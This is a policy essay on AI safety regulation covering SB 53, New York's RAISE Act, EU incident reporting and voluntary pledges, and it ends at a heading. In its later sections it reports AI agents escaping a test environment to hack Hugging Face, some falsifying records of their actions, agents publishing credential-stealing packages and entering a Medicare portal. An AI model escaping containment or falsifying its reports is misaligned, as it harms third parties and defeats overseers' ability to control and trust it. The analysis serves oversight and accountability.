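Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got round a block on internet access, OpenAI paused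 the training and testing of its most capable models with tools. According to the Wall Street Journal, it also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

These pauses are evidence that companies can stop despite competition. But they followed security failures in the companies' own systems, some of which had already affected outsiders. After such a failure, a company that carries on risks losing customers and being investigated. Anthropic's old pledge covered a harder case, in which a model has done no harm yet but the company cannot show that it is safe. The companies that paused also decided for themselves when to start again.

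A promise is fragile in that harder case. Suppose two developers each need three more months to protect a model from theft. If both wait, neither falls behind. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other and removes only part of the danger to the public, because the other's model is still badly protected. The cautious company's investors can then reasonably ask why it should keep its promise.

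The remedy depends on what the companies want. If each would wait as long as the others did, they mainly need proof that the others are waiting, which outside observers could provide. If each would go ahead regardless, observers wouldn't be enough, and stopping them would take a penalty. In Version 3.0, Anthropic says it will adopt stronger safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead, which puts it in the first group, at least on paper.

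On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. If the evaluators are allowed to report what they see, they could give each company better evidence about the other than a press release would. Both pledges are still voluntary, and either company could withdraw its own.

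Three days earlier, Reuters reported that OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules. This is consistent with the competition argument, since a rule that binds every developer keeps careful ones from losing ground to less careful rivals. Williams and Freund make the same point about Anthropic: if unilateral promises fail because rivals don't match them, the company should push harder for regulation. A large developer may also have another motive. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors, according to Baker Botts. A developer can have both motives, so a legislature has to judge the proposed rules on their content.

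### Government access by agreement

The government has also tested models with the companies' consent. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which grew out of the Biden-era AI Safety Institute, has agreements to evaluate models before release for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had submitted models by June 2026, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

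Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), added a second route. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will receive it early. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

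The 30-day period ends when the developer plans to give the model to the other trusted partners. That may be well before the public gets it, although press reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days, and a lobbyist at BGR called the cut a "minor win" for the industry, which still feared that the voluntary system would become mandatory. Because the threshold depends only on hacking ability, the system would not cover a model that was dangerous solely because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

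The administration finished the detailed framework by early August but has kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Some secrecy is sensible, since a published hacking test would help attackers and be easier to game. But the government could publish a list of participants without either risk. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether skipping the review had any consequences for a company.

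### How a promise can acquire legal force

Existing law can punish a company for lying about a voluntary commitment. The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. It has used the Act for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2012, Facebook accepted an FTC order over allegations that it had misled users about privacy. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order.

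The Facebook case also shows a limit, because a first deception usually leads to an order, and the company faces large penalties only if it breaks that order. Some false claims about AI safety might not count as deceiving consumers, because a person choosing a chatbot may not care, for example, how its maker guards against theft. It is also hard to accuse a company of deception when it changes its policy openly, as Anthropic did. Specific false statements are the easiest to punish, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer phrases such as "will aim to". The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and the outcome may clarify how far its power reaches.

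A government can also write a promise into a contract. If a company sells a model to an agency and agrees to test it in a certain way but doesn't, the agency can withhold payment or end the contract. A company that knowingly lies about its compliance to get paid may owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists procurement among the main tools the Trump administration appears to be using to govern AI. Procurement works only on companies that want the government's business, and only if officials are willing to do without the product.

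Statutes can bind companies to their promises more directly, as California's SB 53 does with published safety frameworks. Anthropic has responded by writing a separate document covering its legal duties, which lets it keep more ambitious goals in its voluntary policy without necessarily making them enforceable.

### The argument from speed

Defenders of voluntary standards argue mainly that companies can revise them faster than a legislature can revise a law. Vice President JD Vance has praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Wang and colleagues criticize the 2023 commitments but accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and follow one approach across several countries. Companies can also concentrate on reducing risk when they do not have to worry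 about legal exposure.

Anthropic's policy, for example, changed quickly, going through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. When readers found the wording of version 3.0 unclear, Anthropic corrected it within six weeks. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

But Anthropic could weaken the policy just as quickly. In the policy's first year, the company completed one set of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that rushed tests were worse. That may well have been right, but no outsider had to approve the change. A legislature would probably have taken years to require the new risk reports, but it would also have needed a public vote to remove the duty to pause.

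## What do transparency laws require, and do they change what companies do?

Transparency laws for frontier AI require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on each model they release and avoid misleading statements about the risks. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. There is little evidence so far that SB 53 has changed how companies handle risk.

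### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which gives every frontier developer a few basic duties but applies most of the others only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue.

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must explain the company's approach to ten topics. These include which abilities could make a model catastrophic, how the company tests for them, which safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. Other topics include outside assessments, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used in-house evades the company's controls.

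The statute doesn't set thresholds or prescribe tests. A company that rarely uses outside assessors can comply by describing that practice. Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

Developers must also publish a transparency report whenever they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A smaller developer's report needs only the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all this in the system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a model.

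A developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model that it keeps inside the company. Instead, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Companies may black out parts of the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The statute does not assign any official to check these redactions.

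A large developer breaks the law if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document,
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk or whether it follows its framework,
- fails to report a serious safety incident on time (within 15 days in most cases), or
- departs from its own framework.

A false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that could owe it. Smaller frontier developers have duties too, but the act provides no penalty for them.

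### How New York's RAISE Act differs

New York's final text copies much of SB 53 almost word for word, including the ten topics. The main differences in the version published by the New York State Senate are these:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | Describes how the developer "approaches" each topic | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic |
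| **Summaries of internal risks** | The developer can choose another reasonable schedule | The state must agree to another schedule |
| **Agency** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which the developers pay for |
| **Registration** | None | A statement of ownership and contacts, renewed at least every two years |
| **Usual deadline for incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours |
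| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current registration. This resembles a licence, but developers register by giving ownership and contact details, with no information about whether the model is safe. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), a developer that fails to file is fined $1,000 a day, and the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed.

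The new office may matter more than the penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the rulemaking power of the office's department as broad. If the first frameworks are vague, New York may be able to define what "in detail" means without a new statute. The department has long experience examining banks and insurers, but not judging AI models.

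### Why legislatures settled for disclosure

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stronger bill, SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, to be able to shut a model down, and to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the tech industry. Newsom himself said that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it was not based on evidence about where the technology was heading. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models, which suggests that he cared more about how much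 the bill demanded of developers than about which models it covered.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for advice, and they published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. Like Schuett and colleagues, it argued that governments know too little to write detailed technical rules yet. But waiting is also risky. The report pointed to the tobacco industry, which kept evidence of harm from the public for decades. It therefore favoured policies that reveal evidence, such as disclosure of safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessments.

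Anthropic summed up this approach as "trust but verify", according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. SB 53's preamble credits the group with "sound principles", and the law follows the group's advice on disclosure, whistleblowers and incidents. It follows the advice on outside assessment much less closely, requiring developers only to say how they use assessors. Wiener expects audits to return under California's next governor.

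New York retreated in a similar way. In June 2025, legislators passed a bill that would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In her memo she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how negotiators then replaced much of the text with California's. The amended version dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases. It also does not require audits, though JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* still lists them among the act's obligations.

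Hochul had a point about specificity. A company can easily tell whether it has published a document on ten listed topics, while it has to guess what a court would consider an "unreasonable risk." But disclosure laws achieve this clarity by regulating the document instead of the risk.

Colorado's 2024 act addressed a different harm, discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring and education. It required companies to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems every year. xAI sued, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court blocked enforcement while the case continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, weeks before the original was due to start. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that the new law drops both requirements. From January 2027, companies will mainly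 have to keep records, tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, and respect certain consumer rights (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*).

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to fears of overregulation, strengthened by the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the European Union's decision to delay parts of its AI Act. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the replacement, called the 2024 law "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of" his time.

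None of the three stronger measures took effect. Legislators and governors abandoned them over predicted costs, legal challenges and political pressure, so nobody knows how well they would have worked. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits from 2028.

### How disclosure could change conduct

If every developer publishes its safety practices, outsiders can compare them and ask why one company does less than its rivals. Journalists, customers and prospective employees may think less of that company, and investors may worry that its carelessness will lead to lawsuits or lost business. Prosecutors can also check whether a company's written claims are true.

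A law on toxic chemicals shows that transparency requirements can change what companies do. In 1986, two years after a gas leak in Bhopal killed thousands of people, Congress required American factories to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they released. The law set no limit on the amounts, but it created the federal register that Bennear later used to study planning laws. The economist James Hamilton found that companies named in the first figures lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of publication in June 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen then found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Over the first decade, reported releases fell by nearly half.

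It is less certain how much of that fall the register caused, and how much of it was real. Congress also tightened the rules on air pollution in 1990, and many of the self-reported figures were estimates. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show the large reductions that companies claimed.

Even so, the register's data were easier to compare than AI frameworks are. Anyone can rank factories by the pounds of benzene they release, but each AI developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, so comparing two frameworks takes expert judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. Investors can also estimate what pollution will cost a company in fines and clean-up, but would find it hard to estimate the financial effect of a vaguely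 worded threshold for biological weapons.

### What developers have published

Comparison also requires readers to notice when a framework changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) gathered the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of a revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post, described what had changed. In eight revisions that came with an account, Zhu counted 392 material changes. The accounts clearly identified 36 per cent of them, mentioned only the general subject of another 34 per cent, and left out the remaining 30 per cent.

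Companies were also less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. In their accounts of the changes, they did not clearly identify 70 per cent of those that weakened a commitment, against 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for instance, had set a threshold for AI that sped up research to about twice the pace of 2020–2024. It removed the number and the dates, leaving only a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. Anthropic made 86 material changes in version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause, and clearly identified 28 of them in its account. It did not mention, for example, that it had stopped promising to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

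SB 53 doesn't seem to have made companies clearer about what they change. They did not clearly identify 60 per cent of changes in the three revisions completed before the law took effect, and 67 per cent in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but Zhu suggests a plausible reason for the lack of progress. The law requires companies to justify a material change, which they can do in general terms without listing what they revised. xAI published no account of its revision between December 2025 and June 2026, in which Zhu counted 44 material changes. That does not prove a violation, because the statute doesn't define a "material modification".

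Zhu's figures need some caution because AI models helped with the coding and no one but Zhu checked it independently. The AI coders often disagreed on whether a company had announced a change clearly or only in part. They agreed much more on which changes it had not announced at all, so the 30 per cent figure is more reliable. A study of documents also cannot show whether companies ran more tests or protected their models better.

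The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about safety and other matters, such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the latest edition, published in December 2025. New questions and newly included companies may explain part of the fall. But it still suggests that voluntary disclosure can decline, which is a reason to make it compulsory. The scores are not evidence of whether SB 53 works, because the latest edition came out just before the law took effect.

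The public learns least about models that companies use only internally, although these may be more capable than anything on the market. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) found little guidance on what to reveal about them. It proposes that developers disclose the models' capabilities, how staff use them, the safeguards, and who oversees their use. A company could put this in a public system card or in the confidential reports that SB 53 requires. Confidential reports protect sensitive details, but they cannot affect a company's reputation, so their value depends on what officials do with them.

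### The first accusation and the first lawsuit

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the company's framework called for special safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place.

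OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for that kind of independence. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

Outsiders could make such a detailed accusation only because the company had published its framework. But the company had also written the rule it was accused of breaking, and it defended itself with an interpretation under which it had complied. If a court accepts that kind of defence, developers will have a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

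California's first major lawsuit against a frontier developer over the safety of its testing relied on laws older than SB 53. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI because its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. No action seeking penalties under SB 53 had become public by early December.

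Bonta may have chosen the law for practical reasons. SB 53 provides for fines, whereas he also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. The fines he seeks are $2,500 per violation, so he would need to prove 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53.

Part of the case depends on OpenAI's public statements. Bonta calls its promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found. No court has ruled on the claims yet. If Bonta wins on this point, companies will have good reason to check their safety claims before publishing them, and perhaps to publish fewer voluntarily.

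Bonta wanted more information than the published documents contained, so his office subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office says the company still has not answered its detailed questions. The complaint's claim that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing is based on what the company told his office.

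### Can a company comply with a weak plan?

SB 53 lets a company comply while promising very little, which critics consider the law's main flaw. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says the law requires a company to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", tell the truth about it and stick to it. Suppose one developer promises to hold back any model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, while another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". Both comply, but only the more careful developer has made a promise specific enough to break.

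A company can also lower its own standard. The law gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework, and no official has to approve the change. So a developer that expects to miss a commitment can apparently remove the commitment first and explain later. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, made a related complaint that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

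Supporters reply that disclosure helps legislators write better rules by showing them which practices are worth requiring of everyone and which plans are plainly inadequate. The preamble to SB 53 likewise states that "a robust and transparent evidence environment" helps policymakers recognise good safety practices. SB 53 is itself a precedent for this, since it grew out of the voluntary frameworks.

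The statutes differ in how far they provide for this learning. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and companies covered, but it doesn't have to say whether the companies' plans are adequate. New York's office has a wider task. Its annual reports, starting in January 2028, must include any changes it recommends to the act.

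Officials will learn more if they can compare what companies send them. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. A marked-up copy of the old framework would provide much of this information, and Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions, though it did not for version 3.0. Officials could also ask all developers to report certain test results in the same form, which would give AI a measure closer to the pounds reported in the chemical register. New York may be able to require both through its power to write rules.

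## What must a developer report when something goes wrong?

California mainly requires frontier developers to report incidents to the state when they have already killed or injured someone. The European Union also expects reports of serious cyberattacks by a model, although this expectation comes from official guidance and a voluntary code. Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to report such incidents. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

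### The duties compared

The AI Office in the table is the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models.

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records law; the state may share reports with other American officials | $1 million per violation |
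| **New York's RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | The same | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | Exempt from public records law; the office may share reports with other government bodies | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
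| **EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code** | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Officials must protect confidential information but may share it with some foreign regulators | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
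| **AI Kill Switch Act** (House bill) | A covered incident outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | None reported | $2 million a day |

New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) copies California's list of incidents, but the reporting deadline is different. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives them 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred, so they can't wait for their investigators to finish before reporting it. Smaller frontier developers must report too, but Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) provides penalties only for large ones, as in California.

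Both states require the report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to. Under the EU code, the first report should cover the chain of events, the harm and the company's response. The company should then update it at least every four weeks and send a final version, with an analysis of the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing.

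Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding their own incident reporting duties, as introduced. Lau and colleagues report that one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, is reworking it to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws.

### Harm, near misses and suspicion

If a foreign government steals the weights of an unreleased model, California does not require the developer to report the theft until it results in death or injury. By then the thieves may have been using the copy for months. Under a duty limited to actual harm, officials learn only about failures that got past every safeguard, and not about near misses, which the EU code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

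New York's legislature originally chose a broader definition in the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), which covered the theft or escape of model weights, the critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. An event counted even if nobody was hurt, provided it gave "demonstrable evidence" of a greater risk of critical harm. Legislators dropped this list when they adopted California's text.

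Whether the law covers models in internal use also matters, because developers often use and test their most capable models before releasing them. The California and New York laws cover any model above the compute threshold, whether or not it has been released. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only systems offered to third parties. The EU's AI Act applies to models placed on the European market, though there is some dispute about how far it applies before a model reaches that market.

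A developer may also suspect that its model caused an incident before it has proof. In a computer intrusion, the victim often learns of the attack first, and tracing it to a particular model can take days. The EU code requires a report when a developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved. California's wording gives a company more room to argue that it had not yet discovered an incident.

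### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its agents escaped the test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved joined the attack, and some falsified the records of what they had done. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, also took part. OpenAI says it worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

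OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach, but the research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) doubts that the Act clearly required it to. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that legislators first defined a "serious incident" for AI systems with a specific purpose, and did not adapt the definition when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Of the four kinds of harm the definition lists, only serious harm to property could plausibly cover the breach. The Act appears to use "property" to mean physical objects, in which case OpenAI did not have to report it.

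The Commission's guidelines and the code both avoid this result by including serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither is binding, though the Commission is the only body that enforces these rules. The guidelines cover breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which could be read as covering only attacks on a model. But LawAI points out that the guidelines' examples include "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage, so the attacker can be the model itself. The code also treats hacking by a model as a risk that developers must manage.

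On this broader reading, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July, five days after it identified its agents. The internal model might have fallen outside the Act if no other model had been involved. But LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a report omitting the internal model, which was mainly responsible, would hardly contain the "relevant information" that Article 55 requires. This is a sensible reading of the law's purpose, but a company that wanted to stay silent would have had respectable arguments for doing so. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't settle the matter because, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, it covers only high-risk AI systems.

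OpenAI probably did not have to file a report in California. The breach killed and injured nobody, and it caused far less than the threshold of $1 billion in damage. The falsified records might count as deceiving the developer. SB 53 exempts deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI had designed this one to elicit hacking. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", a judgement that LawAI thinks no developer can make with confidence. The public record also doesn't show whether the internal model exceeded SB 53's compute threshold. If the law did require a report, and OpenAI discovered the deception on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August.

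If New York's act had been in force, the same doubts would have applied, and any required report would have been due by 23 July. The original bill would probably have required a report by then, because the agents had defeated the controls meant to contain them.

The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not have required a report, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside a test and used a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the incident was no longer "structured testing" once the agents reached another company's computers, and that Sol was on sale. If the exclusion did not apply, the 15-day deadline would have been 4 August.

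Some exclusion of this kind makes sense because developers deliberately provoke models into bad behaviour, and reporting every time they succeed would overwhelm officials with routine results. But the exclusion should end when the effects reach somebody outside the test, such as Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI system gained access to an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September. LawAI reports that OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office.

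On the known facts, no report was due in California, because there is no evidence that the access injured anyone or involved deception of the kind SB 53 covers. New York's definition would not have required one either. A European report may have been due under the broader reading, if a model on the European market was involved and the breach was serious enough. The deadline would have been five days after OpenAI became aware of its model's role. If it knew in June, it should have reported by 5 July at the latest, but if it found out in September, a report that month could have been on time. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a report would have been due within 15 days if the system was offered to outsiders and the access happened outside testing.

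A company that monitors its agents badly can therefore have later reporting deadlines than one that monitors them well, so LawAI recommends that California also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

Even a prompt report might not have reached Australia. California's SB 53 lets the state share reports with its own officials and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", which is broader, and the EU may share them with foreign regulators that have agreed to keep them confidential. None of these laws clearly requires the developer to warn the owner of the system its model entered. A duty to do so would probably have helped Australia more than a report to any of the regulators.

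### How California might widen its definition

Executive Order N-9-26 directs California officials to recommend a definition that covers losses of control like the Hugging Face breach. LawAI proposes requiring frontier developers to report certain events whether or not they cause harm: theft of unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and damage to critical infrastructure. The duty would cover all of their general-purpose models, including those below the compute threshold, because more efficient training may soon make smaller models just as dangerous.

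An advantage of these categories is that a company can observe whether they occurred without first estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The proposal also includes near misses and any other incident the developer considers important to public safety. That last category would be hard to enforce because the state would have to prove what the company believed. "Circumvention" would also need an exemption for tests in which researchers try to defeat the controls and nothing gets out.

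### Mandatory and voluntary reports in aviation

American airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, of any accident and of certain serious incidents. These incidents include in-flight fires and flight control failures, even if nobody is hurt. Airlines therefore don't have to judge how close they came to disaster to decide whether to report.

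Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can also report mistakes and near misses voluntarily. This system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

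The Federal Aviation Administration first tried to collect voluntary reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it learns. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation was deliberate or criminal, or caused an accident. NASA has since received more than two million reports. They can reveal a hazard that nobody had noticed, but they can't show how often a mistake happens, because people choose whether to report.

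AI law could require developers to report a list of specified incidents and protect voluntary reports of others. It could also have one office receive voluntary reports and another impose penalties. LawAI suggests a safe harbour for companies that report, or at least a Commission policy of treating companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

Anonymity will be much harder for AI developers than for pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but perhaps a dozen frontier developers. A description of 1,200 agents attacking an AI company would immediately identify OpenAI. The FAA's leniency also applies to individuals who made honest mistakes, whereas immunity for a large company could excuse months of poor security. A narrower protection therefore seems better. Regulators could agree not to use a voluntary report as evidence against the company, but still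 punish violations they can prove in other ways.

### Warner's objection

Senator Mark Warner's complaint that incident reports come too late is a strong objection to a law like SB 53, which mainly requires reports of harm that has already happened. The objection is weaker against a duty to report near misses, because a report of one company's near miss can prevent an accident at another, as the warning from United's crew might have done.

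The events of 2026 offer some support for this reply. In May, two months before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. The Medicare access followed in June. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office, according to LawAI. If officials had heard about both incidents promptly, they could have asked before July how OpenAI was containing its agents. That assumes OpenAI knew about the incidents at the time, and nobody can say whether the questions would have prevented the breach.

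Officials also need to be able to act on a report. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it gets, but SB 53 doesn't authorise it to order a technical investigation, demand a follow-up or share a report with other developers that may have the same weakness. LawAI proposes letting the office compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved and send confidential alerts to companies at risk. Warner told Reuters that the industry might also need an antitrust exemption so that companies can talk to each other (The Straits Times).

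In the same interview, Warner pointed out that nobody would board an aeroplane that hadn't had some outside safety review. Aviation regulators approve aircraft designs before passengers fly in them, and use incident reports to find what the approval process missed. Warner is right that reporting can't replace checks before release, particularly for a catastrophe that may come without a smaller incident first. But a regulator that relied only on those checks would have no systematic way to find out where they had failed.

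### When an employee reports instead

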